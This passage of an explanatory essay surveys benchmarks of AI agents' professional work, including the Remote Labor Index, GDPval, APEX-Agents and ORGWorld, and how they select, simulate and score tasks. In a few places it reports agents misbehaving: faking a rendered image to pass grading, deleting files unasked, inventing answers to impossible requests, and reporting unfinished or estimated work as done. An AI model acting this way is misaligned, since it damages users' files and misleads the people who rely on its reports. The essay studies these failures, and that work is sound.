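The filter also goes out of date. Chen and colleagues judged what AI could do in the first half of 2025, and agents have improved a great deal since. If an agent learned to conduct a good interview, its xbench score wouldn't change until somebody revised the list.

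The filter still makes sense for HSG's purposes. A firm can sell a tool that finds candidates even if people still have to interview them, so an investor wants to know how well agents do the part that a product could take over. Including work that nobody can score reliably would only add noise. But the filter becomes a problem when people use the same score to estimate how much of the profession AI could replace.

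### Paid work that somebody has already done

Another way to get realistic tasks is to buy finished work. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) did this to build *Remote Labor Index*, a benchmark of 240 freelance projects. The team came mainly from the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and Scale AI, which supplies data to AI developers. According to Scale AI, freelance work suits the purpose because each project is self-contained and has a clear brief, a price and a deliverable (the finished work that goes to the client).

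The team started with Upwork's list of 64 categories of work. They dropped categories that involve physical work, such as local photography, and those whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. They also dropped work that graders can't easily inspect in a web browser, such as back-end development (the programming behind a website that visitors never see). This left 43 categories.

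They then advertised for freelancers in each category and hired 358, who had worked an average of 2,341 hours on Upwork. The freelancers supplied 550 past projects at an average price of $41 each. In several rounds of review, the team removed projects that required dealing with people or produced files that the grading software couldn't display. The final set covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. Most projects came from the freelancers' past work, but the team commissioned some and found others online, which it got permission to use.

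Each project consists of the brief, the files the freelancer worked from and the freelancer's deliverable. The average project took the freelancer 28.9 hours and cost $633, but a few very large projects raise these averages. The medians are 11.5 hours and $200. According to Mazeika and colleagues, the completion times match those of a random sample of Upwork jobs.

Graders must be able to inspect the results, so many of the benchmark's tasks ask for things people can look at or listen to, such as 3D models, floor plans, animations and audio. In one project, a client wants a new version of an engagement ring that replaces the rectangular emerald-cut stone with a pointed oval one. The agent gets a picture and a table of measurements, and must deliver a 3D model and realistic images of the ring in rose and yellow gold.

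Human graders study each project's brief and compare the agent's work with the freelancer's. The agent succeeds if its work meets the brief at least as well as the freelancer's does, so that it would be "accepted by a reasonable client as the commissioned work". The automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent succeeds. The team first tried detailed rubrics, but found that a design could meet every criterion and still look unprofessional.

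Three graders judge each piece of work, and the majority decides. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the public leaderboard, reports 94.4% agreement between graders. That figure is weak evidence of agreement on close cases, because almost everything failed in the early rounds. Two graders who each passed 2.5% of projects at random would agree about 95% of the time.

### The Remote Labor Index's results

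When the benchmark came out in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%, or about six projects. According to Scale Labs, 45.6% of the failed projects were of poor quality, sometimes with childlike drawings, and 35.7% were incomplete. Another fault, found in 14.8%, was inconsistency between files, such as a house whose design changed from one view to the next. Some projects had more than one of these faults. The successes were mostly in audio, logos, advertisements, report writing and data retrieval.

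Scores have risen quickly since then. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives 15.8% for Claude Fable 5 in mid-2026, compared with 4.2% for the previous leader, Claude Opus 4.6. By November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%. Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, puts Claude Opus 5.5 at 21.3% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 20.8%.

Part of the rise up to mid-2026 came from better set-ups. The spending limit for each project rose from $30 in 2025 to $50 for most models and $150 for Fable 5 by mid-2026. By then, agents had up to 24 hours and a desktop with more than 30 professional applications. The testers had also added a second agent that inspects the work as a demanding client would and sends it back for revision, which they report improved the results.

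Better models probably explain much of the more recent progress. Anthropic lists Fable 5.1, the version before the current leader, at 17.9%, so the score more than doubled from one version to the next.

The benchmark is expensive to run because people have to inspect the work, and so far a model judge can't replace them. The Center for AI Safety built one and adjusted it until its scores for earlier models matched the human graders', but its scores for newer models were far too high. GPT-5.5 got 17.9% from the model judge and 6.3% from human graders. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 delivered a crude 3D model of a bathroom along with an attractive picture, which it had made with an image generator instead of rendering it from the 3D model. To catch this, a grader has to open the 3D file.

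### How typical is freelance work?

The Remote Labor Index avoids one of xbench's problems. Mazeika and colleagues removed work that they couldn't grade, but they kept a great deal that agents couldn't do, which is why the first scores were so low. The scores rose as agents learned to do more of it. They would have had much less room to rise if the benchmark had been limited to work that AI could already do in 2025.

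The tasks in the Remote Labor Index are closer to real work than those in most benchmarks, because a person completed each project and a client paid for most of them. But Mazeika and colleagues overstate their case when they call the projects a "highly representative" sample of remote knowledge work, since the sample leaves out 41 of Upwork's 64 categories. The freelancers also chose which projects to sell and needed the right to sell them, so the sample probably has too little confidential work and too much work that they were proud of.

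Freelance projects also differ from most salaried jobs in having a clear brief and a price, which made them attractive to Scale AI. An office manager may spend much of the day finding out what needs doing. Even freelancers often have to work out with the client what the client wants. For the benchmark, the freelancer who finished each job supplied the brief and files, and the team asked them for anything missing. The agent therefore starts with information that the freelancer may have had to ask for.

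Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, see the same limitation in the Remote Labor Index, GDPval and APEX-Agents, a benchmark of law, banking and consulting tasks. They expect progress on all three to accompany real usefulness. But they don't think high scores would show that AI could automate whole professions, because the tasks are well defined and relatively self-contained. Hinchcliffe (2026), in *The Looming Labor Cliff*, similarly says that the 41.3% is not the share of the world's jobs that AI will remove.

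The standard for each project is the finished work of the specialist freelancer who did it, often chosen by that freelancer, so it may be tougher than the one many clients apply. A second freelancer might well fall short of it on some projects. An automation rate of 41.3% therefore doesn't mean that a person would score 100%.

### Tasks that experts write

In some professions, finished work is confidential and can't be bought. A nurse can't sell a patient's records, and a law firm can't hand over a client's merger documents. Benchmark designers can instead hire experts to write tasks based on their experience, as OpenAI did for GDPval. This lets designers cover confidential work and fill gaps deliberately, so that a legal benchmark isn't limited to documents that lawyers are free to share.

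Tasks written by experts risk being tidier than the job. An expert who writes a task has to decide what the agent needs and usually supplies it. In real work, much of the difficulty can be in discovering that a file is out of date or that a colleague has the missing figure. Experts may also prefer to write about the interesting parts of their work and forget the routine parts that fill most of the week. xbench's interviews about the working week are a sensible check on this, since they show how people spend their time before anyone picks a task.

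### Typical tasks and tasks that separate models

Some designers deliberately make tasks harder. A writer drafts a task and gives it to a strong model. If the model succeeds, the writer adds complications until the model fails. APEX-Agents has tasks tuned for difficulty, and GDPx's designers look for tasks that the best models usually fail.

Such tasks can distinguish well between models, but they may be unusual in the profession. The following example uses invented numbers for two agents, A and B.

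| | Share of the profession's work | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine tasks | 70% | 100% | 100% |
| Harder tasks | 20% | 60% | 40% |
| Hardest tasks | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Score on a typical mix | | 82% | 78% |
| Score on the harder tasks alone | | 60% | 40% |

With a typical mix of 100 tasks, the standard error of each score is about four points, so chance could easily produce the four-point gap between the agents. A test of 100 harder tasks would separate them by 20 points, a gap that chance would rarely produce. But an employer who read that agent A scored 60% on the harder test would badly underestimate it, since it can do 82% of the profession's work.

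Revising tasks until a model fails them distorts the score further. That model will start near zero in any profession, however much of the ordinary work it can do, so an employer can learn almost nothing about the job from its first score. The method can also be unfair to that model, because the task writers searched for its weaknesses and not for its rivals'. Later gains on the same tasks are still informative, but they are gains on work that the writers picked for being hard.

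In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) think that AI's benchmark scores have run ahead of its economic impact partly because designers often calibrate benchmarks to show progress over earlier models instead of comparing AI with people, and often restrict them to work that is easy to grade. They tested agents on tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects.

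A typical mix of tasks can also be too hard to separate models, as the Remote Labor Index was at first. Scale Labs lists early scores between 0.8% and 2.5%, a difference of about four projects out of 240. Mazeika and colleagues had prepared for this by adding a second measure. Graders judge which of two agents came closer to completing the same project, or whose work is better if both succeeded. The results are converted into an Elo rating, as used in chess, where a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. The rating showed newer models improving steadily while almost all of them were still failing almost every project. At scores between 20% and 40%, the automation rate alone separates the leading models.

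Choosing longer or shorter projects doesn't work well as a way to adjust difficulty when the kinds of work vary. The Center for AI Safety found that agents were no less successful on projects that had taken the freelancers longer. In mid-2026, agents still couldn't do some work that a skilled person does quickly, such as transcribing music or trying out a video game, but they could finish in minutes some coding and digital art that would take a person hours.

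A designer who knows how common each kind of task is can largely avoid the trade-off by including a few routine tasks and many of the harder ones, then weighting the results by each group's share of the work. For agent A, that gives 0.7 × 100% + 0.2 × 60% + 0.1 × 0%, or 82% again, and the scores on the harder tasks still show clearly that it is better than agent B. Interviews like xbench's are one way to get the weights.

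## How closely must the test environment match the workplace?

A task's difficulty depends partly on its environment. Valuing a company is easier for an agent that is given the one spreadsheet it needs than for one that has to find it among 170 files, some from other projects. Anyone testing how agents would cope in an office has good reason to prefer the harder version. But realistic environments tend to be expensive to build, difficult to reproduce or risky to run.

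### Four levels of realism

| Environment | Main gain | Repeatability | Cost | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A prompt with clean files | Designers can cover many occupations | High | Low, apart from grading | Mistakes harm nobody |
| A simulated workplace | The agent has to find and judge information | High, but lower if a language model plays the colleagues | High to build, low to run | Mistakes harm nobody |
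| Live websites and tools | Information is current and searches are real | Low, because the web changes | Low to build, but tasks need constant upkeep | The agent may affect outsiders |
| A company's actual operations | The work and its consequences are real | Almost none | Staff time, plus the cost of mistakes | Mistakes can harm staff and customers |

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index mostly use clean files. Brand and Burnham think this suits freelance projects better than office work, because freelance projects naturally come with little context, while office workers handle many files, systems and tasks at once. The levels can also overlap, since both benchmarks let the agent browse the live web.

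The designer of a simulated workplace decides what has happened at the company, and so can know the right answer exactly. In an example from *AutoBuddy* (2026), three training runs finish at a simulated AI lab, which then rules that staff may compare only runs that used the same data. A program works out the correct outcome from that rule.

Designers who use a live environment, such as the one xbench uses, do not have to build a copy of the internet. An agent that only searches can do little damage there, but one that can send messages or buy things could affect people who never agreed to take part in a test.

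OpenAI estimated agents' success rates from its own actual research work. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), in October agents needed no human help on 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The October rate ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. These tasks are about as realistic as possible, but nobody can repeat October's work with March's agents. Staff may also have learned which tasks to hand over, so a change in the tasks could explain some of the rise. Epoch's tests on its own staff's work are nearly as realistic.

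Testing an agent on a fixed copy of a real company's data is a compromise. Ma, Waters and colleagues (2026) built CompanyBench from the historical data of a financial technology firm. The agent works with real, messy data and can't harm a customer, but historical data can't react to the agent's actions.

### APEX-Agents: simulated projects in banking, consulting and law

In *APEX-Agents*, Vidgen, Mann and colleagues (2026) had teams of professionals act out 33 projects for Mercor's main test of agents. Each person took a role, such as partner or analyst, and one played the client. Over five to ten days they exchanged messages, did research and produced spreadsheets, reports and slides. *Introducing APEX-Agents* (Foody, Vidgen and Nitski, 2026) describes one project, a week of cost-cutting advice for an invented European oil and gas company.

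The material from each project became a "world" for the agent to work in. A world has 166 files on average, along with mail, chat, a calendar and office software. The professionals then wrote 480 tasks that an agent could complete with those files, 160 each for investment banking, management consulting and corporate law.

In one legal task, the agent must decide whether data exposed in a breach counts as personal data under GDPR, the European Union's privacy law. The world includes details of the breach and articles about GDPR, along with an unrelated client's files and privacy laws from outside the EU. Brand and Burnham note that the designers deliberately left in duplicate files and half-finished projects. The agent therefore has to work out which documents matter before it can apply the law.

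The designers turned off web search to keep results repeatable, and put everything the agent needs into the test environment. To check the tasks, they asked experts who hadn't written them to complete 96 of them. The experts took 1.37 hours on average and found minor problems in 10% of the tasks.

A simulation also makes it safe to observe bad behaviour. In 36 of 30,720 runs, or about one in 850, an agent deleted files without being asked to. At a real law firm, that could be a serious incident.

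Building the benchmark took 256 experts, but running it is cheap. *Is Bash All You Need?* (Mak, Suresh and colleagues, 2026), a study mostly by Microsoft researchers, estimates that the models tested cost between $0.40 and $0.73 per task. Running all 480 tasks once would therefore cost roughly $190 to $350, excluding grading.

In January 2026, Gemini 3 Flash had the highest full pass rate, meeting every criterion on 24.0% of tasks. Its mean score, which gives partial credit, was 39.5%. Agents were inconsistent. GPT-5.2 passed 40.0% of the tasks at least once in eight attempts, but no agent passed more than 13.4% of them all eight times. Foody and colleagues say many agents failed because they couldn't handle ambiguity, find the right file or keep track of context.

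Mercor has since listed Gemini 4 Argon first overall, with 82.4%. In November 2026, the top scores on Mercor's public leaderboard for *The AI Productivity Index for Agents* were 95.3% in consulting, 86.9% in banking and 76.7% in law. Mercor now ranks agents by mean score, so these figures are comparable with 39.5%, not 24.0%.

Even that comparison is rough, because Mercor has revised the test. *APEX-Agents 1.1* has 240 tasks in 31 worlds. Mercor (2026) explains that models often gave several answers when information was missing, whereas a banker would normally choose one. Experts audited the tasks three times so that each has a single definite answer, although it may be hard to find, and a new model judge marks down lists of alternatives. Clearer tasks probably raised scores, while stricter marking probably lowered them. On the original 480 tasks, with software from June 2026, Mak and colleagues'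 best mean score was 48.5%, from Claude Opus 4.8. Much of the rise to 82.4% therefore came from the revision, from newer models or from both.

The revision also shows the limits of this kind of realism. Office requests often have no definite answer until someone asks what the client wants. Agents in APEX-Agents can't ask for clarification, so a fair test has to remove that ambiguity. Finding an answer that somebody has already written down is still difficult for them.

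The required output is also simpler than much professional work. In the original version, 422 of the 480 tasks required only a message, which could be as short as a single financial ratio. Vidgen and colleagues surveyed 227 bankers, consultants and lawyers, who spent only 47% of their time on core work such as research and financial modelling. They spent much of the rest on meetings, messages and administration, so testing only core work would leave about half the working week untested.

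### AlphaEval: vague requests from real companies

Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), by contrast, tried to preserve ambiguity in *AlphaEval*. They collected 94 tasks from seven companies, most of which use AI agents in their core business. They spent about a month with each company because the companies' first descriptions of the tasks left out so much. One firm that handles clinical trial data said it needed help "converting Word documents to JSON", a standard format for structured data. In meetings, the researchers learned that the agent would also have to identify the phases of a trial, work out which events trigger which forms, match the fields and check the results against a set of constraints.

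In a recruitment task, the agent receives 24 CVs for an internship at a start-up accelerator and must pick six. Some criteria are clear, such as an earlier internship of more than three months, but one, "passion for cutting-edge technology", is vague. A program compares the agent's choices with the accelerator's actual interview decisions.

The best combination, Claude Opus 4.6 in the agent product Claude Code, averaged 64.41 out of 100 across the benchmark's six fields. The best score in procurement, where much of the work is choosing the cheapest components that meet stated requirements, was 88.09, but the best in recruitment was only 38.91. If the accelerator interviewed six of the 24 applicants, an agent choosing six at random would get a quarter of them right on average. The recruitment score is therefore not very impressive, although it may partly reflect how hard any firm's hiring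 decisions are to predict.

Some failures would be expensive in practice. When a procurement request was impossible to meet because its constraints conflicted, most agents made up a "best effort" answer instead of saying so. In long investment reports, agents sometimes gave a market's size as $50 billion in one section and $80 billion two pages later. These results date from April 2026, and several generations of models have followed, so the scores are a poor guide to what agents can do now.

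Several companies also raised the quality they required during the project because agents had improved. This is realistic, since customers come to expect more, but a score of 64 under the new standard means something different from 64 under the old one.

The requests are real, but the agents worked in sealed software containers rather than the companies' own environments, and each had only a single written request to work from. Lu and colleagues had needed at least weekly meetings to find out what each company wanted, but the agents could not hold any. An agent's score therefore depends partly on how well it guesses what the company would have said.

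### DAYJOB: Tax and problems that nobody assigned

Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026) tests whether AI agents doing tax work point out problems that the client hasn't noticed, which is sometimes the most useful thing an adviser can do. The company, which supplies data to AI developers, released the tax edition in October with 50 simulated workspaces. A typical workspace has about 30 files, such as tax returns, contracts and letters.

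In one case, a client called Anna moved out of her condominium in August 2024. She asks whether selling it in October 2026 or January 2027 would be better for tax purposes. US homeowners can usually exclude up to $250,000 of the gain from tax if they lived in the home for at least two of the five years before the sale. An agent checked both dates and correctly found that either would meet this requirement.

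But Anna will stop meeting it around the end of August 2027. The five years before that date begin in August 2022, exactly two years before she moved out, so if she sold any later, she would have lived in the home for less than two of the previous five years. If the sale fell through and she took too long to find another buyer, she could lose the exclusion. She hadn't asked about a deadline, but a good adviser would mention it. Anthropic's Claude Opus mentioned it in all five attempts, and OpenAI's Astra in none.

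Other workspaces contain similar traps. One client, which services industrial silos, believes it operates only in Alabama, but its dispatch log shows crews working in five states, where it may also owe tax.

An attempt passes if it meets at least 95% of the task's criteria. The highest pass rate was 10.8%, for Claude Sonnet 5.5. Fable 5.1 passed 9.6% of its attempts, and Opus 5.5 passed 9.2%. The differences between these three are too small for their order to mean much. If Surge AI ran every task five times, as it did in Anna's case, Sonnet 5.5 passed 27 of 250 attempts and Opus 5.5 passed 23.

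Agents do far better when tasks are simplified and well defined. In *Human Baselines for Benchmarks*, Barton (2026) compared 12 junior accountants with Claude Opus 5 on four accounting tasks of this kind. Claude scored 100% on all 20 attempts, each in less than ten minutes. The accountants averaged about 37%, and most of their attempts took between 30 minutes and three hours.

The tasks, models and marking differ, so messier working conditions can't explain the whole gap between 100% and 10.8%. Still, it would be rash to infer from the accounting result that an agent could look after a client's tax affairs. It would also be wrong to assume that human advisers would score 100% on DAYJOB: Tax, given how the accountants did on easier work.

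### ORGWorld: a full working day

Most benchmarks give the agent one task at a time, so they don't test whether it can manage several at once. Microsoft's *CORPGEN advances AI agents for real work* reports that three agent systems' completion rates fell from 16.7% to 8.7% as the number of simultaneous tasks rose from 12 to 46.

Each of the 56 environments in *ORGWorld* (Wong, 2026) simulates a nine-hour working day at a company with nine business systems, a handbook and 15 simulated colleagues. The agent handles routine duties while running a project across several departments, and only its colleagues can complete some parts of that project. New events during the day may change what is most urgent.

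Programs check the business outcomes, the timing and any prohibited actions. An agent passes a day only if it completes every required responsibility and takes no prohibited action. Claude Fable 5.2 passed 69.6% of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon passed 55.4%, while 13 of the 18 models passed fewer than 20%.

This strict rule can turn small differences in reliability into large differences in score. Suppose a day has 20 independent duties. An agent that handles each one correctly 98% of the time would pass about 67% of days (0.98²⁰), while one that is right 92% of the time would pass about 19%. The rule makes sense for an agent that works without supervision, but an employer who checks the work every evening might find both agents useful.

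Long, elaborate tests also tend to have few items. Fable's score is based on 56 days, so its standard error is about six percentage points, and chance could account for much of its 14-point lead over Gemini.

*WorkWorlds* (2026) points out that many simulated companies create or reset the environment for each task, and lack a real company's history and the different views that employees have of it. In APEX-Agents, for instance, every task in a project uses the same pool of files. *MiniCorp* (2026) finds that designers usually trade realism against length. One test simulates a company over 132 months, but only as an abstract financial model.

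### How the set-up can lower a score

An agent may fail because its scaffold or environment limited it. Brand and Burnham saw several signs of this in February 2026. The first agents to attempt the Remote Labor Index had one hour per project and little of the relevant software. The test desktop ran Linux, which doesn't support Photoshop or the design program Fusion 360, so agents had to use weaker substitutes. In another set-up, agents made videos with a separate model, Veo 3, which rendered text poorly, so their scores depended partly on Veo's weaknesses.

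But these problems don't explain most of the early failures. Claude Opus 4.5 scored only about 4%, even though the testers had already extended the time limit and installed more software.

Brand and Burnham suspected that the tools in APEX-Agents handicapped the agent, and they expected a scaffold based purely on coding to do better. The agent had to manage 79 tools, many of which were thin wrappers around well-known programming tools that models can already use.

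Mak and colleagues later tested a similar idea by giving the same models either ready-made tools for particular actions or a shell, a command line where the agent can run its own programs. Mean scores were higher with only the shell than with only the ready-made tools, by 4.8 to 7.4 percentage points on APEX-Agents and by 21.8 to 24.5 points on TheAgentCompany, a simulated software firm.

This supports Brand and Burnham only in part, because agents in the original APEX-Agents could already run code. The closest comparison is therefore between having a shell plus the ready-made tools and having a shell alone. Removing the tools raised Claude Opus 4.8's score by 1.3 points and lowered GPT-5.5's by 0.9, so the tools did little harm. But Mak and colleagues used only 20 application tools, so they didn't test the burden of managing 79.

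The same model can also score differently in different commercial agent products. In AlphaEval, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 64.41 in Claude Code but 53.45 in OpenAI's Codex. GPT-5.2 scored 54.91 in GitHub Copilot, 47.59 in Codex and 39.47 in Claude Code. Three repeated runs of the best combination varied by only about two points either way, so chance is unlikely to explain these gaps. A score for the model in the product a buyer would use is therefore more informative than a score for the model alone.

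The set-up with the highest score isn't always the right one to test. A bank may refuse to let an agent run arbitrary programs on its systems and allow only approved tools. For that bank, the lower score with restricted tools is more realistic. A researcher who wants to know the most a model can do should test it with shell access.

### When realism gets in the way

More realism can make scores harder to interpret. On the live web, a score depends on both the agent's ability and the state of the web on the day of the test. Over half of GDPval's tasks involve research, and Brand and Burnham found two public tasks that relied on web pages no longer accessible. They also found that about 5% of tasks are set at a time that has now passed. One asks for an analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025 as if those months were still to come, so an agent tested later can look up what happened.

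A newer agent's score can be lowered by broken links or raised by hindsight. Testing all the agents in the same week largely removes these effects from comparisons between them, but comparing scores from different years requires correcting for changes in the test.

Simulated colleagues create a similar problem. In TheAgentCompany, a language model plays them. Mak et al. had to repair these simulated colleagues because they missed messages, ended conversations too early or relied on outdated information. Without those repairs, an agent could have asked the right person the right question and still failed.

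GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and APEX-Agents all give the agent a single prompt and grade what it delivers, with no colleagues to answer questions or give feedback. In real work, people often decide what they want by discussing a draft. One-shot tests could therefore underrate agents that would improve their work after feedback, or overrate agents that would not ask about a missing requirement.

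*SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026) measured part of this effect using 101 programming assignments in a simulated company, where the requirements are scattered among workplace records and 26 colleagues. The two best models passed about 63% of the tests for new behaviour but completed fewer than 8% of the assignments. Claude Opus 5.5 sent 93% of its first questions to the right colleague, yet obtained only 64% of the requirements that colleagues held, partly because agents didn't follow up when someone put off answering.

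Xuan then gave two models the complete requirements at the start. They passed about 16 percentage points more of the tests, but completed no more assignments. Gathering requirements was therefore difficult, but removing that step wasn't enough to get the work finished. Agents still left parts of the work undone, and 31% of the requirements they reported as complete failed their tests. A score from the realistic version alone couldn't have separated these problems. Designers can learn more by running the same task with and without a realistic feature than by making the whole environment as lifelike as possible.

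## How is professional work scored?

A unit test can show whether a software repair works, but most professional work has no equivalent. Two lawyers can write very different memos that both serve the client well, and a polished memo can rely on a figure from the wrong year. *VeriHarness* (Zhang, Han et al., 2026) points out that a reviewer checking a report may have to trace its claims to their sources, recompute its figures and piece together the requirements from several files.

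Benchmark designers mostly score professional work in one of three ways. They have a model judge mark the work against a rubric, ask professionals to compare it with a human's work, or choose tasks whose results a program can check. These methods measure different things, so the same work can get a high score from one and a low score from another.

### Marking against a rubric

In xbench's recruitment benchmark, the model judge compares the agent's answer with one prepared by a headhunter, writes a short analysis, then gives a mark from 1 to 5. Chen and colleagues convert the marks to a scale from 0 to 100, so each step is worth 25 points. The 78.5 that o3 scored in 2025 corresponds to an average mark of about 4.1.

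An agent's score depends on how much of the headhunter's answer it found and whether it made anything up. Each type of task has its own scale.

| Mark | Naming companies to search | Completing a person's history | Finding people who fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Does not match the headhunter's answer | Does not match, or is mostly invented | Completely wrong, with a lot of invented information |
| 2 | Covers 50%, with unacceptable inventions | Covers 20%, with unacceptable inventions | Wrong, but with less invention, or admits finding nobody |
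| 3 | Covers 85%, with a little that is untrue | Covers 50%, with a little that is untrue | Partly right, with less invention |
| 4 | Covers 95%, with almost no unacceptable inventions | Answers most questions, with no invented experience | Mostly right, perhaps with a few errors or inventions |
| 5 | Covers everything, with no unacceptable inventions | Answers every question, with nothing invented | Matches the headhunter's answer, with nothing invented |

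An agent that finds half of the right companies gets a 2, or 25 points out of 100, while one that fills in half of a person's history can get a 3, or 50 points. o3's overall score of 78.5 therefore doesn't mean that it did 78.5% of the work.

Unlike a simple pass or fail, the scale distinguishes between kinds of failure. An agent that admits it found nobody gets 25 points, while one that names the wrong people and invents careers for them gets none. A headhunter would probably agree with this scoring, since a false lead wastes much more time than an admission of failure.

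Penalties for made-up information may also have affected the rankings. Perplexity's ordinary search product scored 64.4 on recruitment, ahead of its slower research product at 59.1. Chen and colleagues suggest that longer research may have led to more made-up information, although a five-point gap on 50 tasks could easily be due to chance.

### Rubrics built from clients' choices

The influencer marketing tasks need a different kind of rubric because many influencers could suit the same campaign. A judge that checked only for the names the client chose would mark down an agent for finding somebody equally good.

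Chen and colleagues therefore use the client's choices to describe the ideal influencer. An automated system first collects information about each influencer the client chose, such as their audience, how their recent videos performed and which brands they have worked with. A language model summarises the information on each influencer, then uses the summaries and the client's brief to write an itemised rubric. The model judge marks every influencer on the agent's list against that rubric, and the marks are combined into a score for the task.

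For the air fryer campaign, such a rubric might specify someone who reviews kitchen gadgets and has an audience of busy parents in North America. An agent could earn a high mark for finding a suitable person the marketing firm had never considered.

Chen and colleagues treat the score as an estimate of how many of the agent's suggestions the client would choose, but they don't test whether clients choose more of the suggestions when the score is higher. The client's choice is also only a guide to whether air fryer sales will increase, which is what the client is paying for, because an influencer whose profile looks perfect can still sell very little.

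The rubric can also include coincidences, because two to 30 chosen influencers per campaign can be too few to show what the client actually prefers. If a client happened to choose three influencers who film in white kitchens, the language model might list white kitchens as a requirement.

Gemini 2.5 Flash judged both benchmarks and was also one of the models tested. In recruitment it gave itself 60.6, slightly more than the 57.3 it gave the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. In marketing the two models' scores were nearly equal. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the judge may have overrated its own answers. Having another company's model score the same answers would show by how much. Chen and colleagues planned to report later on how well different judges agree with each other and with people.

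### Comparison with a professional's work

The professionals who write GDPval's tasks also supply their own finished work, and nobody has to write down in advance what makes a piece of work good. These professionals have 14 years of experience on average, and other reviewers check each task about five times. The full benchmark has 1,320 tasks across 44 occupations. Patwardhan and colleagues published 220 of them, five for each occupation, and used these for their main results.

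A grader from the same occupation reads the request and any files that came with it, then ranks two or more pieces of work without being told who or what produced them. The win-or-tie rate is the share of comparisons in which the grader judged the model's work at least as good as the professional's.

Each model attempted every task three times, and three graders judged each attempt. That makes nine comparisons per task, or 1,980 per model. At more than an hour per comparison, grading one model takes roughly 2,000 hours of expert time.

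The graders can consider qualities that a rubric might leave out, such as whether a report is well organised or a slide looks professional. But a single rate then mixes substance with presentation. In the first results, Claude Opus 4.1 did especially well on appearance, while GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating accurately. GPT-5 lost mainly because of poor formatting.

Over half of the PDFs that GPT-5 produced contained stray black squares. Patwardhan and colleagues wrote a general prompt that told the model to turn its documents into images and check them before submitting. The squares disappeared, and the model's win rate rose by five percentage points, although the prompt added no knowledge of nursing or accounting. A low win-or-tie rate therefore isn't necessarily evidence that a model lacks professional knowledge, though it is reasonable to count the squares against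 it because a client would care about them too.

The graders could sometimes guess which model had produced the work. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally mentioned its own name. A grader biased for or against AI could have acted on these clues.

### What counts as matching a professional?

People often treat a win-or-tie rate of 50% as the point at which a model matches professionals, but the true point is a little higher. Suppose that two equally good professionals do the same tasks and graders call a share *t* of the comparisons a tie. Each professional wins half of the remainder, so each has a win-or-tie rate of

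(1 − *t*)/2 + *t* = (1 + *t*)/2

If 10% of comparisons are ties and the rate counts both wins and ties, a model needs a rate of 55% to win as often as it loses. A model with a rate of 50% would win 40% of comparisons and lose 50%, so it would still be behind.

Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest rate of wins and ties against experts in the first results, at 47.6%. TechRadar's *Claude just beat GPT-5, Gemini, and Grok in real-world job tasks* gives 38.8% for GPT-5, 34.1% for o3 and 12.4% for GPT-4o. It describes these figures as how often the AI did better than an expert, but they include ties. The best model's rate later rose to roughly 74%, which is well above parity with experts for any plausible share of ties.

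Graders often disagree about whether the model wins, ties or loses. Patwardhan and colleagues score these verdicts as 1, 0.5 and 0. They define the agreement between two graders as one minus the difference between their scores, so a win and a loss count as no agreement, and a win and a tie count as half. Average agreement was 70.8%.

Chance alone would produce much of the 70.8% agreement between experts. Leaving ties aside, two graders who each picked the model's work at random half the time would agree on 50% of comparisons. If the model were so weak that each picked its work only one time in eight, they would agree on 78%. Agreement was highest for the weakest models, so experts probably agree on fewer than 70.8% of the close cases, partly because there is often no right answer about which of two decent reports is better. Averaging over many graders makes the overall rate fairly stable,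 but one grader's verdict on one piece of work is weak evidence of its quality.

Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent tester, runs its own version of GDPval and reports Elo ratings rather than a win-or-tie rate against professionals. In September 2026 it rated GPT-6 Astra about 45 points below GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. With that gap, graders would be expected to prefer Sol's work about 56% of the time. Astra averaged 24 turns per task, compared with Sol's 45, so its lower rating may just reflect less work on each answer.

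On a test of reasoning about professional documents, Astra met every criterion on 31% of attempts, compared with 27% for Sol. The tests differ in their tasks as well as their scoring, so the reversal can't be attributed to scoring alone. Still, a buyer who looked at only one of these results could easily choose the wrong model for the job.

### Checks by program

*Agents' Last Exam* uses almost no human graders. Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) worked with more than 250 experts, who submitted projects they had already completed. Engineers turned these into tasks that a program could check, and other experts reviewed the result. At launch in June 2026, the collection had 1,490 tasks, about 10% of them public.

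Sun and colleagues accept an expert's project only if its result can be checked. They reject "Design an RPG game with monsters", for example, because nobody could say objectively whether the agent had succeeded. They accept a task to reproduce an existing game, because a program can compare the maps and characters with the original. However, much of a game designer's value lies in coming up with the idea, which the accepted task doesn't test.

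Most of the checking programs have two stages. The first is a gate that checks a basic requirement, such as whether the file opens, and work that fails it scores zero. The second scores the quality of work that passes on a scale from 0 to 1.

In one manufacturing task, the agent writes instructions for a machine that cuts a part out of a block. The gate is that the cutting tool must not collide with anything. The program then simulates the cutting and compares points on the finished surface with a reference part:

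score = 0.7 × (share of points within 0.3 mm) + 0.3 × (share of points within 2 mm)

If 80% of the points are within 0.3 mm and all of them are within 2 mm, the score is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 1, or 0.86. If the tool hits the machine, the score is zero, however accurate the shape, just as a factory would reject a program that damaged its equipment.

The benchmark reports both the mean score and the full pass rate. The part that scored 0.86 raises the mean but counts as a failure in the full pass rate.

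Scoring programs are good at catching answers that are plausible but made up. In another task, Claude Opus 4.7 had to simulate how plastic flows into a mould and report figures such as pressure and cooling time. It set up the simulation correctly, but estimated some of the figures instead of taking them from a finished run. A human grader might not have noticed, but the program accepted only figures within 1% of the reference, and Claude scored 0.476 on the task.

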